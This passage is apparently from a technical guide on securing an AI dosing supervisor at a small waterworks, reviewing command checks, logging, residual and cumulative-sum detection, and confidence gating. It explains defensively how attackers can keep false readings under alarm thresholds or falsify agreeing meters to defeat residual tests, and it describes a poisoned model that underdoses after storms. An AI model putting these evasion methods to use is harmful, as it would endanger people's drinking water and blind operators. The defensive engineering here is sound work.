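All four models are small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the state. But the proof holds for a model of any strength, and also for a range test on a number. A dose of 1.4 mg/L leaves 1.0 mg/L in the morning's water and 0.4 mg/L in the storm water, and no fixed range can accept that dose in one case and reject it in the other.

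A plain program that applied the written rules to the state values got all 15 pairs right. Taukoor and colleagues point out that the same rules had defined the correct answers, so this result shows only that the inputs were sufficient. Still, an owner who already has written rules and live readings has little reason to use a language model to apply them.

The researchers conclude that the final check needs current values from a validated source, and that relevant conditions must stay the same between the check and the action. At the station, the check should read the instruments directly instead of relying on the model's readings. It should also run just before the controller receives the dose command, because the water may have changed since a check made five minutes earlier.

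### A simulated check on a distillation column

In July, *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) measured what a simulated check adds to an AI supervisor. The plant was a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by their boiling points. The specification required the lighter liquid to make up 99 percent of the top product and 1 percent of the bottom product. The column is hard to control because correcting the purity of one product disturbs the purity of the other.

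Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed targets for the two purities, and a conventional controller carried them out. Rosenthal compared four configurations:

| Configuration | Source of the purity targets | Controller below | Simulated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Fixed specification | PID | No |
| C1 | Fixed specification | Linear MPC | No |
| C2 | Language model | Linear MPC | No |
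| C3 | Language model | Linear MPC | Yes |

A PID controller corrects an error based on its current size, its accumulated size and its rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to plan several moves ahead. Linear MPC assumes that effects are proportional to their causes, which is roughly true near the operating point where engineers fitted the model.

In C3, the check copies the column's complete state each time the language model proposes targets. It then runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with those targets, keeping the controller working normally and the feed at its current condition. The forecast must meet nine constraints, which cover the purities of both products, the liquid held at the top and bottom of the column, physically possible compositions and flows, and the limits of the actuators. If the forecast breaks any constraint, the check blocks the proposal,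 substitutes the last accepted targets, and logs the margin for all nine. If there are no accepted targets to substitute yet, the run ends.

#### Where the AI helped and where it did worse

Rosenthal measured error as the distance from the specification, accumulated over time. He first compared C1 and C2, without the simulated check, at 16 combinations of feed flow and composition. When the column started away from its specification, adding the language model reduced the 95th-percentile error, which reflects the worst runs, from 162.1 with MPC alone to 58.6. When the column started on specification and the feed then changed, the error was about ten times higher with the language model, at 3.90 compared with 0.38 for MPC alone.

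In the favourable case, called "target acquisition" in the study, the column had to reach the same fixed specification from an unusual starting point. One scenario was meant to raise the purity setpoint, but the test software kept the old value, so the study provides no evidence on following a new setpoint.

Rosenthal attributes the split to MPC's linear model, which becomes inaccurate far from the point where engineers fitted it. There, a supervisor can help by giving the controller intermediate targets and revising them as the column responds. Near the specification, the model is accurate, so the supervisor does best to leave the targets alone, since every unnecessary change adds error.

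The language model also mistakenly treated the disturbed plant's readings as a new specification and moved the targets towards them, so the column drifted further away. This happened in 6 of 10 runs at one operating point and 5 of 10 at another. In a separate test, adding one instruction to the prompt reduced both counts to zero. At least part of the tenfold gap therefore comes from an ambiguous prompt and may not reflect a limit of the model.

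The favourable result is less reliable than the ratio suggests. About 416 of the language model's 800 runs from unusual starting points failed. The comparison also left out nonlinear MPC, which might have handled those starts better than linear MPC. Only 33 of 800 such runs finished with a second model, Nemotron-3-Super. That model also did worse than MPC against disturbances, though by a factor of about two.

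In a smaller test, Rosenthal removed the MPC and put the language model directly above the PID controllers. This setup did worse than the PID controllers alone in all four feed disturbances. The dosing station also has a simple controller under its model. That model is trained for the job and is not a general language model, so the ratios don't apply to it, but the owner should compare it with a fixed dosing formula before assuming that it helps.

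#### What the check changed

At the two operating points where the language model followed the drift, the check reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.46 to 0.77 at one and from 9.48 to 0.60 at the other. But in the runs Rosenthal examined, the column did not return to its specification within the hour.

The check missed the start of the drift because it tested proposals one at a time, and the 30-minute forecast for each early proposal was stable and met all nine constraints. The harm came from the sequence. By the time the check blocked a proposal, the last accepted targets, which it substituted, had already drifted off specification. A dosing check that always returns to the last accepted dose has the same weakness. If the model has lowered the dose from 1.6 to 1.2 mg/L in small accepted steps, the station will hold 1.2 mg/L when the check blocks the next one. An owner could instead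 have the check compare each proposal with a reference dose that an engineer has approved.

In a larger pass of 250 runs, which included 50 without the check for comparison, the check blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Of these blocks, 534 occurred because the purity specification for the top product and its upper safety limit were both 0.99. After a feed disturbance, the controller settled between 0.00004 and 0.0006 above its target, so the forecast exceeded the limit even if the language model had proposed exactly the right targets.

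Rosenthal also reports that the check corrected 318 harmful proposals. This doesn't conflict with the figure of 534, because one count sorts the blocks by cause and the other by effect. By effect, the 590 blocks divide as follows:

- In 318, the check replaced off-specification targets with the specification.
- In 221, it blocked the specification and then substituted the same specification, so nothing changed.
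- In 51, it had no accepted targets to substitute, and the run ended.

At least 262 blocks must belong to both the 534 and the 318, since the two add up to 262 more than the total. In those cases the language model had proposed poor targets, but the check blocked them because the purity forecast was slightly over the limit, and it would have blocked good targets as well. Blocking the poor targets was useful, but it isn't evidence that the check could separate harmful proposals from sound ones.

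The same overlap explains an odd result at the column's normal operating point. In three of the five scenarios, the check blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run, which left the language model with no influence after the first cycle. The error stayed the same or fell, and much of the benefit came from removing the model's influence. After a 20 percent drop in feed flow, for example, the median error fell from 0.198 to 0.061.

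At another operating point, the lack of margin between the specification and the limit made the column inoperable. The specification failed the forecast check at the first cycle, when there were no earlier targets to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended there. Rosenthal's main recommendation, which the study did not test, is to place the specification slightly inside the limit. The dosing station does this with a target of 0.8 mg/L and a minimum of 0.5. If its owner set both at 0.8, a tiny dip would block every dose, and operators would soon start switching the check off.

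The study did not test faulty or falsified measurements, because the check copied the column's true simulated state. The check also used the same equations as the plant, while a real owner's simulator would only approximate the station. The reported detection rate of 100 percent does not measure how well the check would work with bad sensor data or an approximate simulator, because, as Rosenthal explains, the check's own forecasts also defined which proposals counted as unsafe.

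### Fixed priorities and tests that cannot be offset

Some designs turn an unacceptable command into an acceptable one instead of rejecting it. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, illustrates this with a cow barn that has one fan. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature above 5 °C. On a very cold day these goals conflict, because a faster fan removes carbon dioxide but chills the barn.

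A separate controller calculates the fan speed for each constraint, and simple selectors pick the larger or smaller value. The constraint with the highest priority goes last, closest to the fan. Leaving out the barn's upper temperature limit, the logic is:

fan speed = max(speed needed for clean air, min(speed that keeps the barn warm, normal speed))

Suppose the normal speed is 50 percent, but keeping the barn warm requires no more than 20 percent and keeping the air clean requires at least 35 percent. The inner selector outputs 20 percent and the outer one raises it to 35, so the barn gets colder but the air stays acceptable. Engineers gave air quality priority over warmth when they arranged the selectors.

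Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, applied this structure to language models. Each control loop has its own agent, which manages one measured quantity, and selectors with fixed priorities resolve conflicts whatever the agents propose. They tested the design on four simulated days of dairy-barn ventilation, with a small model running offline on a consumer graphics card. They also tried a version with a Claude model coordinating the agents. The fixed rules guarantee how conflicts are resolved, so it's hard to see how that guarantee would survive if a language model made the final choice.

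The dosing station could use the same logic:

dose = min(2.5, max(lowest dose that leaves 0.5 mg/L, dose proposed by the model))

In the storm, the lowest adequate dose is 1.5 mg/L. The selector would raise the model's 1.4 to 1.5, and the station would not need to fall back on an old value. If the water used up 2.2 mg/L, the lowest adequate dose would be 2.7, but the cap is applied last, so the station would dose 2.5 and only 0.3 mg/L would remain. The water quality manager has to decide in advance whether the cap should override the lowest adequate dose, and operators should get an alarm when it does.

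For advice from language models, a check may also have to judge the evidence and procedure behind a proposal. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, published a framework for testing this offline. It turns each piece of advice into a structured record and applies five hard tests:

1. The record is complete and refers to things that exist in the plant.
2. The evidence is available, valid and consistent with the plant's state.
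3. The advice addresses the relevant hazard, or passes the decision to someone else.
4. The action is within the adviser's authority and follows procedure.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A record that fails any of these gates gets no overall score. For records that pass, admissibility, which covers authority and procedure, counts for 20 percent of the score. If the framework used only a weighted average, an unauthorised action with perfect marks elsewhere would score 0.80 and could rank above a permitted but less efficient one.

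The framework also accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as answers when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. In one of its distillation cases, the model must escalate because it has no authority to act. The model can't widen its authority by claiming that the situation demands it. It also can't shorten the simulation to hide a delayed effect, so at the station it couldn't use the ten-minute forecast that misses the storm water.

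Misra and colleagues have released rules for two example plants, a stirred reactor and a distillation column. Owners can use this work to organise a check, but it does not show how often models pass, because no model scores have been released. The check is best suited to revealing cases where a correct diagnosis is followed by a forbidden action.

### Approving a harmful dose on false readings

If an intruder has altered the readings that a check uses, the check can approve a harmful dose and log a comfortable margin. In the earlier attack, both analysers read 0.6 mg/L too high on a day when the water uses up 0.8 mg/L. The model lowers the dose in steps from 1.6 to 1.0 mg/L. Every dose is within the range, no step exceeds 0.3 mg/L, and the analysers never read below 0.8 mg/L, so the state rule allows each decrease.

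The result of the simulation depends on which readings it uses. If it estimates chlorine use by subtracting the analysers' reading from the dose, it gets 0.2 mg/L instead of the correct 0.8. It then forecasts that a dose of 1.0 will leave 0.8 in the water, and approves a dose that really leaves 0.2. If it estimates chlorine use from temperature and turbidity instead, it gets 0.8 and rejects any dose below 1.3, so the attack would leave at least 0.5 mg/L in the water.

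That protection works only if the other meters are correct, and they are in the same dosing control zone as the analysers. If an intruder froze the turbidity meter at its morning value during the storm, the simulator would predict that 1.0 mg/L would remain after a dose of 1.4 mg/L. The check would approve the dose, but only 0.4 mg/L would actually remain.

Taukoor and colleagues tested their models with clean, current values but not with stale or noisy ones. ADMITBench examines evidence before consequences, but its scenarios include flags that mark which sensors to trust. A real plant has to produce those flags by monitoring its readings, and a command check can act on a flag only after something else has detected the fault.

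## Monitoring: detecting false inputs and a failing model

Evidence that a reading is false can come from network traffic, the physical process or the model's own behaviour. All of it is easier to interpret with a good record of what the model read and did, so the owner of the dosing station should start with the log. The station's numbers are again illustrative.

### What to record about each dose

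One record per dose could hold what the model read, what dose it wrote, whether the command check accepted it and what the operator did. An engineer would need this information if, for example, residents complained on Friday that their water had smelled of chlorine on Wednesday night.

| Field | Example | What it helps the engineer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:35 | The order of events |
| Inputs | Both analysers 0.2 mg/L, flow 500 m³/h, 12 °C, low turbidity | Whether the dose made sense for those readings |
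| Model version | Hash of the signed package | Whether the approved model was running |
| Output | 2.2 mg/L | What the model asked for |
| Identity | The AI supervisor's own certificate | Whether the model, a person or another program wrote the dose |
| Command check | Passed, with 1.4 mg/L forecast to remain | Which tests ran and how close the dose came to failing |
| Command | 2.2 mg/L, read back from the controller | Whether anyone changed the dose after the check |
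| Operator response | Low-chlorine alarm acknowledged at 02:37, no hand sample | What people knew and did |

In this record, the analysers read 0.2 mg/L while the command check expected 1.4 mg/L to remain. Someone who compared the two numbers that night could have caught the false readings.

In their joint guidance, CISA and its partners advise owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and to give the AI an identity in the log that is "distinct from any typical machine or user identifiers". In a plant where the model only advises, the log needs to identify both the model that suggested a dose and the operator who entered it.

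SR 2.8 in IEC 62443-3-3 covers the logging of auditable events. The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR2-SR-2-8* paraphrases it as requiring that the system be able to record security events such as logins, configuration changes and operator actions on safety-critical commands. The matching requirement for single products is CR 2.8 in Part 4-2. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, a drive maker's manual, lists six fields that such a record needs: timestamp, source, category, type, event ID and result. A record could read "02:35, AI supervisor, control system, setpoint write, event 1207, success". This leaves out the readings, the model version and perhaps the dose. An owner who wants those fields should ask for them in the contract.

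SR 6.1 covers access to the log, which The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR6-SR-6-1* describes as making records available to authorised people or automated tools. SR 6.2 covers continuous monitoring, and The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR6-SR-6-2* gives passive network monitoring as an example. At the station, the monitoring system run by the town's IT department does both jobs. ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026*, a 2026 draft amendment to Part 4-2, would change the product versions of both requirements.

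Part 3-3 also covers storage capacity and what happens when logging fails, according to the catalogue of iTeh, a standards seller. Capacity is no problem here, because at 288 doses a day and a kilobyte per record, a year of records takes up about 105 megabytes. The owner should still make sure that a full disk triggers an alarm and doesn't stop the dosing.

Programmable controllers often produce minimal logs, so investigators have to rely on network captures and the records of supervisory software, according to *Cyber security of OT networks*, a survey of attacks and defences by Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues (2025). The station therefore writes its records outside the controller, and the monitoring system keeps a copy that an intruder in the dosing zone can't delete.

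### What network traffic can reveal

Control networks are easier to watch than office networks because the same machines exchange the same messages all day. The model's server should send the broker one message every five minutes. A monitor that receives a copy of the traffic can raise an alarm if two messages arrive in one cycle, if the server tries to contact the historian or if an unknown device appears.

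Monitoring should be passive. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) warns that aggressive scanning can destabilise controllers and other old equipment, and that deep inspection adds delay.

Network monitoring can't verify that a reading is true. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, a report published by NIST, point out that an attacker who controls a sensor or controller can send false values while keeping to the usual addresses, protocols and connection patterns. Detecting such values requires checking them against how the physical process behaves, such as how chlorine levels change.

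### Comparing readings with a prediction

A residual is the difference between what a sensor measures and what a calculation predicts it should measure:

*r*(*k*) = measurement(*k*) − prediction(*k*)

Here *k* counts the five-minute cycles. At the station, the water takes 30 minutes to reach the analysers, so the prediction is the dose from 30 minutes ago minus the chlorine the water should have used up since then. That use is estimated from the water's temperature and turbidity. With a dose of 1.6 mg/L and an estimated use of 0.8 mg/L, the prediction is 0.8 mg/L. If an analyser reads 0.81 mg/L, its residual is 0.01 mg/L.

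In the earlier attack, both analysers read 0.6 mg/L too high. They show 1.4 at first, against a prediction of 0.8, so the residual is 0.6. The model then lowers the dose to 1.0. Half an hour later the analysers show 0.8 again and the operator sees nothing wrong, but the prediction has fallen to 0.2, so the residual is still 0.6. A monitor that compares readings with predictions can therefore detect the attack long after the displayed readings return to normal.

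The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a limit. Sensors are noisy, so the limit can't be very small. If the owner sets it at 0.1 mg/L, an attacker can hold a false reading 0.05 mg/L from the true value indefinitely.

A cumulative-sum test catches smaller errors by adding them up:

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k* − 1) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

*S* starts at zero. In each cycle, the monitor adds the size of the residual to *S* and subtracts an allowance *b* for ordinary error. If the result is negative, the monitor resets *S* to zero. It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold.

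Suppose *b* is 0.03, the threshold is 0.2, and a steady, noiseless residual of 0.05 mg/L begins. Each cycle adds 0.02 to *S*, so *S* equals the threshold on the tenth cycle and exceeds it on the eleventh, at 0.22, which raises the alarm.

| Steady residual (mg/L) | Added to *S* each cycle | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 or less | Nothing | Never |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 21st cycle |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 11th cycle |
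| 0.10 | 0.07 | 3rd cycle |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 1st cycle |

Urbina and colleagues found that tests that take past residuals into account, like this one, performed better than tests that check each moment separately. But an attacker who keeps the residual below 0.03 never triggers the alarm. The owner can't prevent this by setting *b* to zero, because *S* would then climb on noise alone. *b* has to be larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation.

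Some attacks will always go unnoticed, so the owner needs to know how much harm they could do. In another paper, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues describe attackers who closely follow the expected behaviour and add false information at each step in amounts too small to raise an alarm. Their survey proposes comparing detectors by the harm an undetected attacker could cause at a given rate of false alarms. The station's test is good by that measure, because an attacker who stays under 0.03 mg/L can only lower the chlorine from 0.80 to 0.77 mg/L, which is harmless.

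#### Where the prediction comes from

That limit on harm depends on how the monitor predicts the next reading. Some monitors use only earlier readings, and the crudest of these predict that the next reading will equal the last one.

Suppose an attacker overwrites the readings so that they rise by 0.025 mg/L every cycle. The crude monitor bases each prediction on the previous false reading, so the residual is only 0.025 mg/L each time. That is under the allowance, so *S* stays at zero. After 24 cycles, or two hours, the analysers show 1.4 mg/L instead of 0.8, and the monitor has raised no alarm.

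A monitor that predicts from the dose doesn't follow the false readings. Its prediction stays at 0.8 mg/L for the first half hour, so the residual grows by 0.025 mg/L each cycle. *S* reaches 0.23 on the fifth cycle, when the readings are only 0.125 mg/L too high. Urbina and colleagues likewise found that models of a plant's inputs and outputs work better than models of its outputs alone. They add that a model linking several sensors is the second-best option when the people who run the plant won't help.

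### False readings that agree with each other

An attacker who knows how the monitor makes its prediction can try to falsify everything the prediction depends on. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that such an attack can defeat a residual test completely.

Grid operators can't measure every quantity they care about, so they estimate the state of the grid from many meters. In the simplified linear model that Liu and his co-authors used, the readings *z* depend on the true state *x* through a table of known numbers *H*, plus some meter error *e*:

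*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings *z* and computes the residual *z* − *Hx̂*. If the residual is too large, at least one meter must be wrong.

Now suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by an amount *c*, and adds *Hc* to the readings. These are exactly the changes the meters would show if the state had really shifted by *c*. The new estimate is *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is:

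(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The new residual equals the old one, so if the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever the size of *c*. A better threshold or a longer memory won't help, because the residual is the same.

The simplest example is a monitor that only compares the station's two analysers. Both should show the same true value, so an attacker who adds 0.6 mg/L to both readings moves the estimate from 0.8 to 1.4 mg/L and leaves the residual at zero. If the monitor also checks the analysers against a prediction from temperature and turbidity, the attacker would have to alter those meters' readings until they implied a chlorine use of 0.2 mg/L. The prediction at the normal dose would then be 1.4 mg/L, which matches the analysers.

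The attacker needs to know *H* and to control enough meters. Liu and colleagues showed that with *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, controlling any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is enough. In a large grid, far fewer can be enough, because each meter measures only a small part of the system. In simulations of standard test grids, an attacker who chose the weakest spot needed only four meters. On the largest grid, which had 1,122 meters, shifting one chosen quantity by a chosen amount took ten meters in most cases.

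#### An independent measurement

With two analysers and one unknown, the formula shows that an attacker must falsify two meters to hide an attack. A third sensor raises that number to three, so an attacker who can't reach it can't stay hidden. The obvious candidate is the trip's own chlorine sensor, whose reading can leave the safety zone through a one-way gateway.

When the attack begins, the two analysers read 1.4 mg/L and the trip's sensor reads 0.8 mg/L. The best single estimate is the average of the three readings, 1.2 mg/L, which leaves residuals of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 mg/L. The monitor detects from these residuals that something is wrong.

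It can't identify which sensor is wrong, though, and the residuals are misleading because the largest belongs to the trip's sensor, the only accurate one. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in power grids, where several bad readings that agree can give a good meter the largest residual. A program that automatically discarded the sensor with the largest residual would lose the only correct reading, so somebody should take a hand sample instead.

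The third sensor also has to be physically independent. If all three draw water from the same sample pipe, anyone who tampers with that pipe can falsify all three readings, no matter how well the owner has separated their networks. The hand sample should come from a different tap for the same reason.

A measurement further along the process can also reveal an attack. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used the link between two stages of a water treatment system to detect attacks downstream from where they happened, with cumulative-sum and bad-data tests. At the waterworks, a chlorine sensor at the outlet of the storage tank could serve this purpose. It would react hours later than the trip's sensor, but an attacker would also have to find it and falsify its readings with the right delay.

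### Drift and unfamiliar water

A model can also fail while every sensor reads correctly, and the residual doesn't reveal this. If a poisoned model gives the water too little chlorine, the predicted and measured chlorine levels are both low and still agree, so the owner has to monitor the model separately.

Drift appears as a growing gap between the model's target and the measured result. The station's model has a target of 0.8 mg/L. If the analysers read 0.7 mg/L half an hour after a dose, the dose was too low for that water, and the error is 0.1 mg/L. The monitor can record this error for every dose and compare each month's errors with those from the first month after installation.

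Averaging the error over all doses can hide the worst failures. Suppose a model poisoned with false storm records underdoses by 0.3 mg/L in the first hours after a storm, and those hours make up 2 percent of the year. They add only 0.006 mg/L to the average error for the year. The owner should therefore compute the error separately for clear, cloudy, warm and cold water.

CISA and its partners attribute drift to data that the training records didn't represent. Their worked example of monitoring is a model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. It uses statistical process control, a long-established way to spot values outside a process's normal range, and shows the results on the screens operators already use.

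Drift takes weeks to show, but a check for unfamiliar inputs can warn the owner before the model has made any mistakes. Testing each reading against its range in the training records isn't enough, because a combination of readings can be new even if each value is ordinary. For example, the records may include cold, clear water and warm, cloudy water, but no water that was both cold and cloudy.

One way to detect inputs unlike the training data is to measure the distance to the nearest training record, with each quantity divided by its normal spread. Suppose the spread is 5 °C for temperature and 1 unit for turbidity. Today's water is at 5 °C with a turbidity of 4, and the nearest record is at 15 °C with the same turbidity. The distance is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 spreads. If most days lie within 0.2 spreads of some record, today's water is unlike the training data, and any dose the model outputs is a guess.

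Unfamiliar readings are often true, for example after an unusual storm. False readings can also look very familiar. If an attacker replays last Tuesday's readings, their distance from familiar data is close to zero. The station therefore needs to check both whether readings are familiar and whether they are true.

| Event | Network traffic | Residual | Checks of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses the model's password from another computer | Detected | Missed | Missed |
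| Tampering with the analysers makes both read 0.6 mg/L too high | Missed | Detected | Probably missed |
| An attacker makes every meter in the dosing zone agree on false values | Missed | Detected only with an independent sensor | Probably missed |
| A poisoned model underdoses after storms | Missed | Missed | Detected, if storms have their own average |
| The works switches to a new reservoir | Missed | Perhaps detected | Detected as unfamiliar |

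### How many alarms are real

The station runs 288 cycles a day, or 105,120 a year. A test that raises a false alarm in only 0.1 percent of cycles sounds excellent, but it produces about 105 false alarms a year. Suppose there is one attack a year and the test catches it with 90 percent probability. The share of alarms that come from attacks is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 105) = 0.0085

Assuming one attack a year, which is probably too high for a small waterworks, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 117,000 cycles.

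This is why CISA and its partners tell owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. They also warn that alarm errors distract operators and can cause further human error. An operator who has checked 60 false alarms since January may check the next one less carefully.

Requiring alarms from two different tests, such as a residual and a comparison with the trip's sensor, helps more than requiring two alarms in a row from one test. This holds as long as the same fault doesn't set off both tests. Two alarms in a row would cut the false alarms to about one in ten years if errors in successive cycles were independent, but they usually aren't. A fouled analyser is still fouled five minutes later, so its second alarm adds little information.

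The false alarm rate an owner can accept depends on what happens after each alarm. If every alarm stopped the chlorine pump, 105 alarms a year would do more harm than most attacks. If each one instead leads to a ten-minute hand sample, that is little work at about two a week, and some of the samples will find a fouled analyser that needed cleaning anyway. An alarm can also reduce the model's authority until somebody has taken the sample.

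### Four detectors on a reactor test loop

*A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, compares how well four learned detectors work on real industrial data. The data come from the laboratory's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, which circulates liquid sodium as some reactors do but has no nuclear core.

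The researchers chose 214 of the loop's nearly 12,000 data points and reduced each to one value every 30 seconds. They trained the detectors on 30 days of clean data and tested them on several hours of data altered to imitate attacks. The 12 attack scenarios included false flow rates, coordinated changes to thermocouples, delayed readings and replayed data. They ran each scenario at five strengths, from 1 to 100 percent of the maximum, and did about 240 experiments in all.

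The metric was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen moment during an attack a higher score than a randomly chosen normal moment. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

| Detector | What it looks for | Mean AUC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change point | Sudden shifts in a sensor's usual statistics | 0.785 | 0.219 to 1.000 |
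| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | Readings that differ from a forecast based on the last 25 minutes | 0.636 | 0.568 to 0.823 |
| Dependency violation | Sensors that no longer move together as they used to | 0.621 | 0.000 to 0.823 |
| Autoencoder | Combinations that a network trained on normal data can't reconstruct | 0.580 | 0.091 to 0.920 |

The simplest detector did best in 10 of the 12 scenarios. The easiest attack to detect was one coordinated across several sites, with a mean AUC of 0.739 over all four detectors. The hardest, at 0.592, was "precision trust decay", which rounds readings to fewer decimal places, so that 23.47291 °C becomes 23.5 °C, and adds some noise.

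Precision trust decay also pushed the change-point detector below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Rounding removed the small natural variations that the detector treats as change, so normal data looked more suspicious than attacked data. An attacker could exploit this deliberately. The LSTM did best on precision trust decay, at 0.689, which supports running more than one kind of detector.

Stronger attacks were mostly no easier to detect than weak ones, and two kinds became slightly harder to detect as their strength increased. Blakely and colleagues suspect the increases were too small to cross the detectors' thresholds. They also did little tuning and regard the scores as a lower bound.

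Even so, these scores fall far short of what a plant needs. An AUC averages over every threshold, including those with far too many false alarms. The LSTM and the autoencoder used a threshold at the 85th percentile of their errors. If 15 percent of normal values exceed it, a detector that produces one value every 30 seconds will cross the threshold 432 times a day, before applying any rule that an error must persist. The dosing station has only a handful of sensors and its chemistry is well understood, so I expect a residual based on the dose to work better there than any of the four.

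#### Telling an attack from a fault

The Argonne team also tried PRO-AID, an existing diagnostic system that checks whether readings from several sensors together satisfy equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. It can also calculate quantities that no sensor measures, such as the flow in one branch of a pipe, from nearby measurements. When the readings don't satisfy an equation, PRO-AID ranks the likely causes by probability. An engineer can trace a diagnosis back to a particular equation, which isn't possible with an autoencoder's error score.

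In one example, researchers added 5 °C and some noise to the reading from a thermocouple near a heat exchanger. The false temperature broke the expected relationship between the exchanger's inlet and outlet temperatures. It also rose above the heater's setpoint of 250 °C, yet the heater stayed on. The researchers took this second mismatch as a sign of an attack, because with an ordinary sensor fault the controller would have responded to the reading by switching the heater off.

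That reasoning works for only some attacks. The researchers changed recorded data, so the real heater controller never received the false temperature. If an attacker tampers with the thermocouple itself, the controller does receive it, and the heater switches off just as it would with a fault. At the dosing station, the model receives the false analyser readings and reacts to them, so this test would label the attack a fault. An owner shouldn't close an investigation just because the equipment responded consistently to a wrong reading.

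When Blakely and colleagues altered two thermocouples together, the result of the heat-exchanger check barely changed, much as Liu and colleagues' proof would suggest. Blakely's team expects other equations to expose such an attack, but gave no detection scores for the physical method.

### A monitor that can reset the process

Some researchers want the monitor to respond to intruders as well as detect them. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, to do both without human intervention. They tested it on an emulated network with three supervisory computers and two controllers, each running a water tank.

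Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts, which show how much traffic passed between parts of the network and to particular machines. It uses these counts to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset removes the intruder by rebooting the machine, changing its network address and renewing its credentials, but it can also interrupt the process.

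The researchers gave each outcome a cost, and the agent learned to keep the total low:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Intruder has scanned a supervisory computer | 0.2 per period |
| Intruder has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| Intruder has learned how it controls the tanks | 3.5 per period |
| Intruder has corrupted a tank's process | 10 per period |
| Reset of one computer | 2 |
| Reset of one tank's process | 3 |

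These numbers determine how sure a defender must be before it interrupts a process. The researchers compared the agent with a simple rule that resets a process when the expected penalty for leaving it alone exceeds a threshold based on the penalty for a reset. If the threshold is 3 and the penalty for leaving a corrupted process alone is 10, the rule acts once the probability of corruption passes 30 percent (0.3 × 10 = 3), when the process is still more likely to be healthy. A reset penalty of 3 might be fair for a water tank that can wait a minute, but the owner of a chlorine pump would have to choose the number very carefully.

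The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them every period. Against three kinds of simulated attacker, its costs came close to those of an agent that could see everything. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves. Defenders aren't given such a model for a real intruder. Le and Stadler didn't study whether the agent works on other networks or against other attacks, and they leave operational safety to future work.

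At the dosing station, such an agent would miss the attacks that matter most, because false chlorine readings don't change the number of packets. It could also do damage by resetting the pump's controller by mistake. If the pump stops for three minutes while the controller reboots, 25 cubic metres of water leave without chlorine. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so if it wrongly reset the controller in 0.1 percent of them, it would do so nearly three times a day.

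In Ghanem's design, a learned policy proposes a change, such as stricter logins for vendors or closer inspection of commands, and a fixed safety layer determines whether to carry it out. If the layer rejects the change, the system defaults to a harmless option, such as changing nothing. In Ghanem's simulation of a small factory, attackers reached the physical process in 24.7 percent of episodes with fixed defences, 7.1 percent with threshold rules and 3.3 percent with the learned policy. The threshold rules also raised more false alarms. These figures come from the system's designer and cover one simulated site, so they are better evidence for the idea of a safety layer than for its performance in a real plant.

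Pogorelec suggests a simpler use of the Stockholm work: keep the estimate and drop the automatic reset. A screen could show the operator a 40 percent chance that someone has broken into the model's server, and the operator could decide what to do. If an owner lets the agent act, it becomes a second AI system that can change the plant. It needs its own identity, a short list of permitted actions and logging, like the model it protects.

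## Confidence gating: reducing the model's authority when its inputs are in doubt

An alarm about a false reading protects the town's water only if the dose changes as a result. In confidence gating, a small program called the gate reduces the AI supervisor's authority as doubts about its inputs grow. If the doubts are serious, a fallback controller takes over, which is a simpler automatic or manual way of setting the dose. Gating is a compromise between switching the model off at every alarm, which would lose much of its benefit because many alarms are false, and leaving it in charge until somebody has taken a hand sample, which could mean an hour of badly dosed water. In the examples below, the fallback is a fixed dose of 1.6 mg/L, and all the station's numbers are illustrative.

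### Why a model can be confident about false readings

The gate uses two estimates. Model confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. Input trust is an estimate, made outside the model, of how likely the model's inputs are to be true.

One common way to measure model confidence is to train several copies of the model on different samples of the records and compare their outputs. Suppose the station has five copies. On a day with unusual water, they propose doses from 1.3 to 2.1 mg/L, a wide spread that gives good warning. In the earlier attack, both analysers read 0.6 mg/L too high, so all five copies receive the same false readings, which look normal for water that uses up little chlorine. They all propose 1.0 mg/L, to within 0.02, when the water needs 1.6.

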